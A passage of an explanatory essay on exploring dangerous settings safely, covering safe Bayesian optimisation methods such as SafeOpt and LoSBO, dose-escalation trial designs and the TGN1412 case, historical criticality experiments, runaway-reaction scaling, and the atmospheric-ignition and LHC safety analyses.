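They then added a separate constraint, limiting the quadrotor's rotation speed to half a radian per second, because a quadrotor about to lose control tends to oscillate. With this limit, the program explored settings with more damping and stopped before it broke the constraint. Later they had the quadrotor fly circles one metre in radius, with limits on both rotation and position error, and the program tried only settings that kept within both. Using what it had learned at 1 metre per second, the program worked up to 1.8 metres per second.

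The crash happened because the hazard entry was badly written. The program stayed within its limit, but a good position score did not mean the aircraft was stable. Rotation speed is also an indirect measure of danger, but it rises before a crash and can be measured on flights that end well, and a useful safety measurement needs both properties.

### When the goal and the hazard move together

The chemist kept separate models of yield and pressure, so a yield reading never changed her estimate of the pressure. Some methods assume outright that the quantities are unrelated. In *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the objective and all the constraints are independent. Their method adds a pessimistic estimate of each constraint to the search, and they tested it in simulations, including one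 of adaptive cruise control.

Assuming the constraints are independent keeps the models small and makes it possible to multiply probabilities. If each of $q$ constraints holds with probability $1-\delta$, all of them hold with probability $(1-\delta)^q$, which is 77 per cent for five constraints at 95 per cent each. But the assumption raises this figure very little. Without it, the probability that at least one constraint fails is still no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, 25 per cent, so all five hold with probability at least 75 per cent.

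The safe set also doesn't need $f$ and $s$ to be independent. The lower bound on the margin comes from readings of the margin, so it remains valid even if high yields always come with high pressures. A known correlation does provide extra information, and Berkenkamp and colleagues show how to use it by adding a shared term to the kernel, so that a reading of one function also shifts the prediction for the other. A chemist with a poor gauge and an accurate balance could then use the yield to sharpen her estimate of the pressure. But if she has the shared term wrong, a reassuring yield will shrink her uncertainty about a pressure she has hardly measured, and the program may admit settings it should exclude.

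Correlation also changes which runs are dangerous, and it can concentrate the danger in the results she hopes for, as with the active catalysts. Suppose she expects a margin of 4 bar at some setting, with a spread of 2, so the probability of danger is 2.3 per cent. Suppose heat raises both the yield and the pressure, giving yield and margin a correlation of −0.8. If she then learns only that the yield was two spreads above her prediction, the probability that the run also passed 40 bar is 25 per cent.

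### Rules of thumb in place of valid bounds

The guarantee holds only if $\beta$ is large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of sets $\beta$ by a rule of thumb, usually to 2, 3 or 4, instead of calculating it, and that this voids the guarantee.

They tested whether this matters. They generated 100 random functions whose norm they knew, and drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. With $\beta = 2$, the true function left the supposed confidence interval at one or more points in 27 per cent of the sets on average. This rate varied greatly between functions, so a good record on one problem is weak evidence about the next. They then tested SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm in which one function is both the goal and the constraint. In 10,000 runs on a single function, it tried at least one unsafe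 setting in 2,862.

Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, is to calculate $\beta$ from a bound that a computer can evaluate:

$$\beta_n = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\!\left(\mathbf{I} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}\right)\right)}$$

$R$ limits the size of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes. For the chemist after her first run, both are 1 and the determinant is 101. If the true margin at the seed is 15 bar, the norm of her margin function must be at least 1.5. With $\delta$ at 0.01, $\beta$ is therefore at least 5.8 instead of 2. The lower bound at 11 ml a minute drops from 9.1 bar to −0.9, so she could not take even one step of 1 ml and would need smaller steps and more runs.

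Choosing $B$ is a harder problem. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of describing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Their results for the same 100 functions show that guessing too low is unsafe and guessing too high stops the search. In the table, final performance is how far the search's best setting got from the safety threshold towards the true maximum.

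| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Calculated $\beta$, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Calculated $\beta$, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Calculated $\beta$, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
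| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

The last row is their other remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision altogether. The user supplies the steepest possible slope $L$ and the largest possible measurement error $E$. If a run at $x_n$ gave a reading $y_n$ of the safety function, the program admits a new setting $x$ when

$$y_n - E - L\,|x - x_n| \ge 0$$

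The proof is that the true value at $x_n$ is at least $y_n - E$, and the function can fall by no more than $L\,|x - x_n|$ between $x_n$ and $x$. If both limits are right, the setting is certain to be safe, with no failure probability $\delta$. The Gaussian process still chooses among the admitted settings, but a bad model now only slows the search, and the user can adjust $\beta$ freely.

Suppose the chemist's margin never falls by more than 5 bar for each extra ml a minute, and her gauge is never wrong by more than 2 bar. After the first run, the margin at 12 ml a minute must be at least 15 − 2 − 5 × 2 = 3 bar, so 12 qualifies, but 13 does not. After the second, the margin at 14 must be at least 12 − 2 − 5 × 2 = 0, so 14 just qualifies. The third run admits nothing new. She takes the same steps as before, but now she can say exactly what she is relying on, and a colleague who knows the reaction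 can dispute it. A colleague might well do so, because the pressure rose by 1.5 bar per ml between the first two runs and by 3.5 between the next two, and pressure rises more and more steeply when a reaction is beginning to run away.

The near-perfect score in the table is partly due to how the test was set up. Fiedler and colleagues obtained $L$ by measuring the slope of each function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent, which is impossible when the function is unknown. They also have no proof that the method explores everything it safely could, although it did well in their trials. They warn that a noisy reading close to the threshold may look like a violation when the true value is safe. Doubling $E$ avoids this but makes the safe set smaller.

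Practice has changed little since. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 papers on tuning controllers with real hardware. They find that most practical applications of safe optimisation still set $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 or 3. They think this often invalidates the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. They cite a team working on autonomous racing that traced safety violations to wrong settings in the Gaussian process. Many researchers now fix these settings beforehand, but Stenger and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how to choose them for a function that is truly unknown. They also call finding a bound on the slope "not trivial", and suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

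The number of adjustable quantities is another limit. The usual algorithms check every point on a grid, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical for more than about three quantities. They offer a variant of LoSBO that instead searches the region around each setting already tried and keeps the same safety proof. According to Stenger and colleagues, the vast majority of hardware studies tune fewer than ten quantities.

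Stenger and colleagues also distinguish safe optimisation from constrained optimisation, in which only the final setting has to satisfy the limits and the search may break them along the way. Some methods in between allow a fixed number of failures. If a limit only concerns feasibility, constrained optimisation will probably find a good setting sooner. If it concerns safety, a reviewer should ask for safe optimisation, and ask who supplied $\beta$ or $L$ and on what evidence.

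### Benefit and toxicity in patients

Doctors who test a new drug at several doses separately record whether each patient's disease responds and whether the patient has a severe side effect. Peter Thall and John Cook's EffTox design, published in 2004, uses both records to choose the dose for each new group of patients.

The doctors set two limits in advance, for example that at least 20 per cent of patients should respond and no more than 30 per cent should suffer severe toxicity. After each group of patients, a statistical model updates the estimates of both rates at every dose. A dose stays open while there is still a reasonable probability, perhaps 10 per cent, that it meets each limit. The next group receives the open dose with the best balance of benefit and toxicity, on a scale the doctors fix beforehand by naming combinations they consider equally good. The trial doesn't skip untried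 doses when increasing the dose, and it stops if no dose remains open.

The chemist's program excludes a feed rate until the data show that it is safe, while EffTox allows a dose until the data show that it is probably unsafe. As an example, consider a single dose by itself, with all toxicity rates treated as equally likely at the start. If three of the first six patients have a severe side effect, there is a 13 per cent probability that the true rate is below 30 per cent, and EffTox still allows the dose. If four do, the probability falls to 3 per cent and EffTox excludes it.

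The doctors would find it hard to apply a rule as strict as the chemist's because their measurement is much coarser. Her gauge shows how close each run came to 40 bar, but a yes-or-no record of toxicity doesn't show how close a patient came to harm, so the doctors learn about the limit partly by counting people who have already been harmed. Where they have a graded measurement that rises before the harm does, such as the level of a liver enzyme in the blood, they can partly tell how close a patient is to the limit.

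Separate rates for benefit and toxicity also don't show how often the same patient has both. Suppose three drugs each help half of patients and cause a severe side effect in 30 per cent. With the first drug, the two outcomes are independent, so 35 per cent of patients benefit without the side effect. With the second, only responders have the side effect, so that figure is 20 per cent. With the third, only non-responders have it, so the figure is 50 per cent. EffTox can model this association, but its scale of desirability uses only the two overall rates, so it would rank all three drugs equally.

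## When the quantity studied is itself the danger

A chemist looking for the best yield can also watch the pressure for signs of danger. A physicist who wants to know how much uranium will sustain a chain reaction has no second quantity to watch, because the amount she is looking for is also roughly the amount at which her experiment becomes dangerous. She can still find that amount without reaching it, by taking measurements on smaller, harmless amounts.

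### The approach to criticality

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to in the next generation. If $k$ is 0.5, a neutron from an outside source leads on average to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on. The total, including the first neutron, is

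$$M = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

Physicists call $M$ the *multiplication*. It grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1. At $k = 1$ the chain reaction keeps going without the source, and the assembly is *critical*.

*Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin et al., 2021), a history of wartime work at Los Alamos, explains how to measure $M$ without knowing $k$. The physicist counts neutrons from a source with no uranium present, then counts again with some uranium in place. $M$ is the second count divided by the first, provided the source, the detector and their positions stay the same.

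She then plots $1/M$ against the size of the assembly. Since $1/M$ equals $1-k$, it falls from 1 to 0 as the assembly approaches criticality. Suppose it is 0.5 with 10 layers of uranium and 0.25 with 15. It has fallen by 0.25 in five layers, so it should reach zero at 20. She can therefore estimate the critical size from two assemblies in which every chain died out.

Plotting $M$ itself would mislead her. $M$ is 2 at 10 layers and 4 at 15, so a straight line through those points gives a harmless-looking 6 at 20 layers, where the true multiplication has no limit.

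Even the plot of $1/M$ may curve. If the physicist measures 0.12 at 17 layers, the line through her last two points reaches zero between 18 and 19 layers, so going straight from 15 to 19 would have taken her past criticality. A common rule is to add no more than half of the remaining layers estimated from the plot. This would have allowed her to go from 15 to 17. Half of the remainder would then have been less than one layer, so she would have needed thinner layers.

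The wartime measurements show how well the method can work far below the critical mass. By 1945 physicists at Los Alamos had measured multiplication in bare spheres of enriched uranium weighing up to 14 or 15 kg, and nobody built a critical one until 1951. Hutchinson and colleagues later used the wartime readings to estimate the critical mass of pure uranium-235 at 50.8 kg, give or take 2.5, compared with the modern value of 46.4 kg. The largest sphere weighed less than a third of the modern value, so the physicists could have estimated the critical mass to within 10 per cent while staying far from danger.

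But the estimate was too high, which is the dangerous direction. Someone who relied on it and assembled 48 kg would have believed she was nearly 3 kg below the critical mass when she had already passed it. Estimates from the smaller spheres were even more scattered. Hutchinson and colleagues note that the prediction becomes more accurate as the multiplication increases, so the most useful measurements are those closest to the threshold.

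### Chicago and Los Alamos

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university sports ground. They began stacking layers of graphite and uranium on 16 November 1942 and measured the neutrons inside the pile as it grew. Fermi worked out an index, based on the inverse of the neutron intensity, that would fall almost to zero as the pile became critical. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 320 at the 19th, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. Extending straight lines through successive pairs of readings to zero gives a critical size of about 37, 57 and 50 layers. These estimates probably varied partly because purer graphite and uranium arrived during the work. Fermi's later calculations put the critical size between the 56th and 57th layers, and the team stopped after the 57th.

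Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the finished pile below criticality. On 2 December George Weil pulled the last strip out a little at a time, often six inches, while others took readings. As long as $k$ was below 1, the neutron count rose after each pull and then levelled off, but after one more pull that afternoon it kept rising.

Reaching criticality was the purpose of the experiment, and it did not put the experimenters in immediate danger. About 7 in every 1,000 neutrons from uranium fission emerge late, some by many seconds. While $k$ exceeds 1 by less than that share, the reaction depends on the late neutrons to keep growing, so it grows slowly enough for someone to stop it. Above that point, called *prompt critical*, it can multiply many times over in a fraction of a second. The target at Chicago was therefore $k = 1$, and the hazard began at about 1.007. Fermi could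 move in steps much smaller than that difference, and a colleague stood by with an axe to cut a rope and drop an emergency rod into the pile.

The physicists who died at Los Alamos also knew how close they were to a supercritical assembly. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, around a 6.2 kg ball of plutonium. As he moved another brick over the stack, the neutron counters showed that adding it would make the assembly supercritical. He had learned this without making the assembly supercritical, but as he drew the brick away, it slipped and fell onto the stack, and he died 28 days later.

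On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was using the same plutonium to show colleagues how to build such an assembly. He held up one edge of a beryllium shell with a screwdriver, and the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. Because this was a demonstration, he had little or nothing to learn from it, but it exposed him to the full danger of the experiment.

The Los Alamos experiments differed from Chicago's mainly in what a slip would do. If someone at Chicago had let go of the rope, an absorber would have fallen into the pile and stopped the reaction. At Los Alamos, a falling brick or shell carried the assembly past prompt critical in one movement, however carefully the experimenter had planned his steps.

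Two other accidents at the laboratory help to distinguish wrong predictions from dangerous handling. In June 1945 experimenters were filling a tank with water around a plastic box of uranium blocks. The box leaked, and the assembly went supercritical before the tank was full. A plot of $1/M$ against the water level outside the box could not have shown what water inside it would do. In April 1952 two people independently made an error in a calculation, and a team brought together too many uranium plates, 11 in all. The rules required a plot of $1/M$, which would have made the problem obvious, but nobody had drawn one. Daghlian had died despite a correct reading, but this team's wrong prediction exposed nobody to radiation because they were moving the plates by remote control from a distance.

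After Slotin's death, the laboratory adopted rules that covered both kinds of failure. Experimenters had to predict the critical point from measurements taken below it, and to bring the parts together slowly enough for people to react. Each assembly needed two independent devices that could shut it down. People could work beside an assembly only if it would take several unlikely, independent accidents at once to make it critical. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, only one experimental criticality accident in the United States has killed anyone since.

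### How far one safe trial reaches

The physicists could predict from theory how $1/M$ should behave. Someone tuning an unfamiliar device may have no such theory, and needs another reason to believe that the next setting will resemble the last. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses a limit on slope. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the setting $x$ that maximizes a function $f$, and must never try a setting where $f$ is below a threshold $h$. One application is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord. Doctors want the strongest muscle response, but settings with a poor response are often painful and set back recovery.

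As in the LoSBO rule, if $L$ is the steepest possible slope, $f$ can fall by at most $L\,d$ over a distance $d$. With exact readings, a step of length $d$ from $x$ is therefore safe as long as

$$d \le \frac{f(x) - h}{L}$$

The numerator is the margin. With a margin of 10 and a slope of at most 2, the experimenter can safely move 5 units.

She doesn't know the true slope. Suppose it is 1 in the direction she is going, so the threshold is 10 units away. Her steps then shrink as follows.

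| Trial | Distance from the start | Margin found | Next safe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Each step covers half the remaining distance, because her limit on the slope is twice the true slope. She can get as close to the threshold as she likes without crossing it. With a more cautious limit of 10, her first three steps would have taken her only 2.7 units. If she had wrongly assumed that the slope could not exceed 0.5, the formula would have allowed a first step of 20 units, far beyond the threshold.

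Measurement error stops her earlier. If she can measure each value only to within 1 unit, she has to subtract 1 from every margin before dividing by the slope limit. She then can't go past a distance of 9, where the whole remaining margin could be error.

Sui and colleagues define the region she can explore by repeating this rule. Start with a set $S$ of settings known to be safe, and let $\varepsilon$ be the measurement error. Add every setting that the rule admits:

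$$R_\varepsilon(S) = S \cup \{x : f(x') - \varepsilon - L\,d(x',x) \ge h \text{ for some } x' \text{ in } S\}$$

Repeating the same operation on the enlarged set until it adds no new settings gives the **largest reachable safe set**. In the example, this set runs up to 9, although settings between 9 and 10 are also safe. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that has the same precision and relies on the same slope limit could establish that a setting outside this set is safe.

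The best setting may therefore be out of reach. Suppose that settings beyond 14 are safe and much better, but those between 10 and 14 are unsafe. The experimenter can't skip the gap, because whenever the rule admits a setting, it also admits every setting nearer the seed. SafeOpt is designed to find only the best setting within the reachable set. To explore the far side, she would need a second safe seed there, perhaps from someone else's records, or a theory that gave her more information than the slope limit does.

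The theorem behind SafeOpt guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the program tries only safe settings and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one, but only if the confidence intervals are extremely wide. By the paper's formula, an experimenter on her tenth trial who accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure would need an interval of more than 300 standard deviations either side of the prediction, even under mild assumptions about the function. A search could make no progress with intervals that wide, which helps to explain why experimenters usually set the width by rule of thumb.

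Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other programs, one that ignored safety and one that always chose the most promising setting it could show to be safe. In tests on recordings of 351 spinal stimulations in rats, the program that ignored safety soon picked an unsafe setting, while the other two very rarely did. On randomly generated functions, the second program did worse than SafeOpt because it sometimes passed over settings at the edge of the safe set that looked poor, and so never reached the better ones beyond them.

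Fiedler and colleagues note that some popular variants of SafeOpt leave out the slope limit when calculating the safe set. These variants rely entirely on the confidence intervals of a Gaussian process, as the chemist with the pressure gauge did.

### The most informative trial has the smallest margin

To enlarge its safe set, a program must choose which safe setting to try next. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) chooses the most uncertain candidate and notes that it usually lies on the boundary of the safe set. Bottero and colleagues instead calculate how much a trial at one setting would reveal about the safety of another.

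Let $\Psi(z)$ be 1 if the setting $z$ is safe and 0 if not. Their measure is the mutual information between this variable and the reading $y$ that a trial at $x$ would give:

$$I(\{x,y\};\Psi(z)) = H[\Psi(z)] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H[\Psi(z) \mid x, y]\big]$$

This is the expected information gain again, with the safety of $z$ as the target question. The average has no exact formula, so they replace the binary entropy with a close approximation, which in bits is

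$$H[\Psi(z)] \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\pi \ln 2}\left(\frac{\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\right)^{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu(z)$ is the predicted margin at $z$ and $\sigma(z)$ is its spread. A computer can then evaluate the average over readings directly from a formula. The program searches over pairs of a safe setting $x$ and any setting $z$, and tries the $x$ from the highest-scoring pair.

Suppose the chemist with the sealed vessel no longer cares about yield and only wants to know how fast she can feed the reaction. She has made one run at 10 ml a minute, which left a margin of 15 bar, and her safe set extends to 12 ml a minute. Her model gives a 13 per cent probability that the vessel would burst at 14 ml a minute, so her uncertainty about whether that rate is safe is 0.56 bits. The approximation above gives the following comparison of her choices for the next run.

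| Feed rate of next run (ml/min) | Expected information about whether 14 is safe (bits) | Probability that this run bursts the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | Negligible |
| 11 | 0.20 | About 3 in 100 million |
| 12 | 0.32 | About 3 in 1,000 |

She would learn almost nothing by repeating the run at 10, because she already knows the margin there. She would learn the most from a run at 12, because the pressure there is still uncertain and is closely related to the pressure at 14. This is why the program tests the edge of the safe set first.

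A reviewer should look at the last column. By choosing 12 ml a minute over 11, the program gains about 60 per cent more information and multiplies the danger by about 100,000. Its score does not penalize the added danger, because it treats all settings in the safe set as equally safe. Users should therefore expect such a program to use up whatever margin it has. The chemist can protect herself by entering a threshold of 35 bar for a vessel that bursts at 40. The safe set would then end at 11 ml a minute, and she would get 0.12 fewer bits of information from this run.

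The program doesn't stay at the edge forever. Once it has learned what it can about the settings outside the safe set, a trial further inside may score higher. Bottero and colleagues prove that if the safe set stops growing, the uncertainty within it eventually shrinks towards zero. A trial inside can also be better from the start if readings near the edge are much noisier. In their later paper, they define the reachable safe set without a slope limit. It consists of the settings that could be reached safely no matter which of the well-behaved functions allowed by their model is the true one.

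### Small samples of new reactions

A chemist can also study the danger of an untested reaction by using less material. Chemists put a few milligrams in a calorimeter, an instrument that measures heat, and warm the sample slowly. Even if it decomposes violently, it releases too little energy to hurt anyone. The energy released per gram doesn't depend on the amount of material, so at least this result also applies to a large vessel.

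The temperature a reaction reaches in a small vessel does not predict the temperature it will reach in a larger one. A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If a chemist makes the vessel ten times as wide in every direction, the mixture produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times the surface. A small sample may therefore shed heat quickly enough to stay cool, even if the same reaction would run away in a larger one.

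A simple model shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose the rate of reaction doubles with every 10 K. Let $r$ be the temperature above the cooling bath at which the mixture would settle if warming did not speed it up. The actual difference $\Delta T$ must satisfy

$$\Delta T = r \cdot 2^{\Delta T/10}$$

For vessels of the same shape, $r$ is proportional to width. If $r$ is 1 K for a 100 ml flask, the equation gives these results.

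| Volume | Temperature above the bath |
|---|---|
| 100 ml | 1.1 K |
| 1 litre | 2.6 K |
| 10 litres | 8.2 K |
| More than 15 litres | No steady temperature |

A chemist who scaled up tenfold each time would see the temperature difference rise from 1 K to 3 K and then to 8 K. Above about 15 litres, $r$ exceeds 5.3 K and the equation has no solution. The mixture then produces heat faster than it can lose it at every temperature, so it keeps getting hotter until the reactants run low. The chemist might have expected a difference of only about 30 K at 100 litres. The curve becomes vertical just before 15 litres, so no slope limit based on the smaller vessels would have been valid.

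The remedy is to prevent heat loss while keeping the sample small. In an *adiabatic* calorimeter, heaters keep the surroundings at the same temperature as the sample, so almost no heat escapes. A sample of only a few grams then behaves like material in the middle of a large vessel.

Its container still absorbs some heat, and chemists correct for this with the *phi factor*:

$$\varphi = 1 + \frac{\text{heat capacity of the container}}{\text{heat capacity of the sample}}$$

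If the two heat capacities are equal, $\varphi$ is 2, and the true temperature rise is twice the measured one. A measured rise of 50 K then means a true rise of 100 K, enough to burst a vessel whose limit is a rise of 80 K, although the vessel would look safe without the correction.

Multiplying by the phi factor is valid only if the same reaction continues over the whole temperature range. The measured sample never got more than 50 K above its starting temperature. If a second reaction begins 70 K above the start, the test would have missed it, and the temperature rise in a large vessel could be far more than 100 K. A second reaction of this sort occurred at T2 Laboratories, and an unforeseen reaction also made the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test much larger than its designers had predicted. The chemist should therefore heat a small sample through every temperature the large vessel could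 reach, including those it would reach if the cooling failed.

### Dose escalation in patients

Researchers usually use phase I trials, the first trials of a drug in people, to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. In cancer medicine, doctors have traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better, so they look for a dose at which severe side effects are still acceptably rare. The toxicity they measure is also what can harm the patients.

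The traditional method is the *3+3 design*. Doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive the next higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the doctors move up only if none of those three has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, the doctors stop raising the dose and usually recommend the one below.

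Three patients provide very little evidence. If the true rate of severe side effects at some dose is $p$, the probability that the doctors move up from it is

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 \times (1-p)^3$$

Under the 3+3 rule, the chance of moving to a higher dose is 91 per cent if the current dose harms 10 per cent of patients, 49 per cent if it harms 30 per cent, and still 17 per cent if it harms half. The rule also ignores most of what the doctors have learned, since the decision at each dose depends only on the patients who received that dose.

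John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed the *continual reassessment method* in 1990 to make better use of the data. Doctors first guess the toxicity rate at every dose. A model with a single adjustable number, $a$, links the doses, so a result at one dose changes the estimates for every dose. In a common version, the estimate for each dose is the initial guess raised to the power $a$. The model updates $a$ after each patient or small group, and the next patients receive the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to a target.

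| Dose | Initial guess ($a = 1$) | After few side effects ($a = 1.2$) | After many side effects ($a = 0.7$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 35% | 28% | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 44% | 62% |

With a target of 25 per cent, the doctors would begin with dose 3 if they trusted their guess. If early patients tolerated the drug well and $a$ rose to 1.2, the recommendation would rise to dose 4. If many had severe side effects and $a$ fell to 0.7, the recommendation would drop to dose 2. The estimate for dose 4 would then rise from 35 to 48 per cent, even if no one had received that dose.

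In simulations, the continual reassessment method generally finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 design. But it depends on the curve, much as SafeOpt depends on the slope limit. Critics of the original version worried that it could move patients to high doses too quickly, and later versions usually start at the lowest dose and do not skip any on the way up. In 1998 James Babb, André Rogatko and Shelemyahu Zacks added a limit, typically 25 per cent, on the estimated probability that the next dose is too high. This limit is similar to a safe set, but far more permissive than any the chemist would accept for her vessel.

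When doctors record only whether each patient has a severe side effect, as with EffTox, they normally have to harm some patients to find the dose limit. The physicist's neutron count, by contrast, rises smoothly long before the assembly is critical.

### The TGN1412 trial

All of these methods need a safe first dose. On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, doctors gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells, and gave two others a placebo. The antibody dose was 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, all six men developed a *cytokine storm*, a violent release of immune signalling molecules, and their organs then began to fail. They survived after intensive care.

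The protocol called for gradual escalation, and later groups were to receive 0.5, 2 and 5 mg per kilogram, but the harm came at the first dose. The drug's developers had used the monkey results as a safe seed for humans, dividing the dose by 500 to allow for differences between the species. Researchers later found that certain T cells carry the drug's target in humans but not in the monkeys, so no dose given to monkeys could have revealed the reaction. The monkeys were like the first region in Young's hidden-coin example, where a million observations give no information about the second region.

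Dividing by 500 also made the dose look much smaller than it was. After the trial, a British government expert group led by Gordon Duff estimated that 0.1 mg per kilogram would occupy about 90 per cent of the drug's targets on human T cells. In the simplest model of binding, the share of targets occupied at dose $D$ is $D/(D+K)$, where $K$ is the dose that occupies half of them. If 0.1 mg per kilogram occupies 90 per cent, $K$ is about 0.011 mg per kilogram, and the dose that occupies 10 per cent is about 0.0012 mg per kilogram, some 80 times lower than the men received. The planned increases to 0.5, 2 and 5 mg per kilogram would have raised occupancy only from 90 per cent to nearly 100, so most of the range in which the effect could change lay below the first dose.

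The group recommended basing first doses of drugs of this kind on the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in humans, as well as on the dose that animals tolerate. It also recommended leaving enough time between volunteers to observe each one's reaction. At Northwick Park the infusions started about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before anyone could see how the first would react. If the doctors had waited a few hours after the first infusion, they would have learned as much about the danger from one injured man as they did from six.

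Another team later tested the same antibody, under the name TAB08, in healthy volunteers. They started at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the 2006 dose, and worked up to 7 micrograms. None of the volunteers had a cytokine storm, and the researchers measured an effect on the immune system at the higher doses.

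## When a single trial could be irreversible

Fermi's team could stop after any layer of graphite, and the researchers who retested the London antibody could begin with a thousandth of the earlier dose, so both groups could start with a milder version of the danger. Researchers can't do this with a hazard that multiplies by itself. One infected laboratory worker can start an epidemic, whereas a few milligrams of explosive can release only a small amount of energy.

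Suppose each case of a new disease infects two more people on average, with the number varying at random from case to case. In the simplest model, the probability $q$ that the chain from a single case dies out satisfies

$$q = e^{-2(1-q)}$$

The solution that applies here is $q = 0.20$, so one infected worker has an 80 per cent chance of starting an outbreak that keeps growing, however much of the pathogen the laboratory held.

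A reviewer can't run the trial to find out whether the hazard event would occur, so she needs a substitute. The binary entropy of the danger probability limits how much a trial can reveal about its own hazard event, but that limit doesn't apply to a substitute, because the substitute may carry no danger. A calculation can settle a question with two equally likely answers, which provides a full bit, without endangering anyone. Its value depends on how reliably it predicts the real trial's outcome.

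### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the American atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei fused. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the neighbouring air and carry the reaction around the world. Testing a smaller bomb first would not have made this safe, because a self-sustaining reaction would spread just as far from a small explosion.

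Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, doubted from the start that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and Emil Konopinski worked through the details. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated 1946, the year after the first test. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature.

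They called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". It falls as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose 60 per cent more energy than it gained. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". A bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to reach such a temperature. Even then, they expected hot electrons to pass so much energy to light that the reaction would stop.

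This calculation is a good substitute for the real trial because it concerns the same air and the same bomb. It also covers every temperature, so the physicists didn't need to know exactly how hot the explosion would get. They still needed the right rates of energy gain and loss, but they had no good measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory.

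Arthur Compton, who directed the wartime research in Chicago, seems to have remembered the result as a probability. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million, and that the calculation gave slightly less. Bethe rejected this account in 1976, writing that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was impossible.

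The written calculation supports Bethe, since it gives a ratio of energies and no probability. Physics determines whether air can burn in this way, so a probability could only describe how sure the physicists were of their numbers. Calculating that probability would require an estimate of the error in the safety factor. If a typical error were 10 per cent, a factor of 1.6 would be 4.7 standard deviations above the danger point of 1, and the probability of ignition would be about one in a million. If a typical error were 20 per cent, the probability would be nearly 1 per cent. Both figures assume that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. They also overstate the danger, because no bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the factor falls to 1.6. A figure like three in a million therefore means little without an error estimate, and Buck's account doesn't give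 one.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

Physicists who plan colliders can look for similar collisions that already happen in nature. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008) replied in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

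When a cosmic-ray proton of energy $E$ hits a proton that is nearly at rest, the energy available to make new particles is

$$E_{\text{collision}} \approx \sqrt{2\,E\,m_p c^2}$$

where $m_p c^2$, the energy equivalent of the proton's mass, is about a billion electronvolts. To match the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (14 TeV), a cosmic ray needs about $10^{17}$ electronvolts. Physicists have recorded cosmic rays a thousand times more energetic than that.

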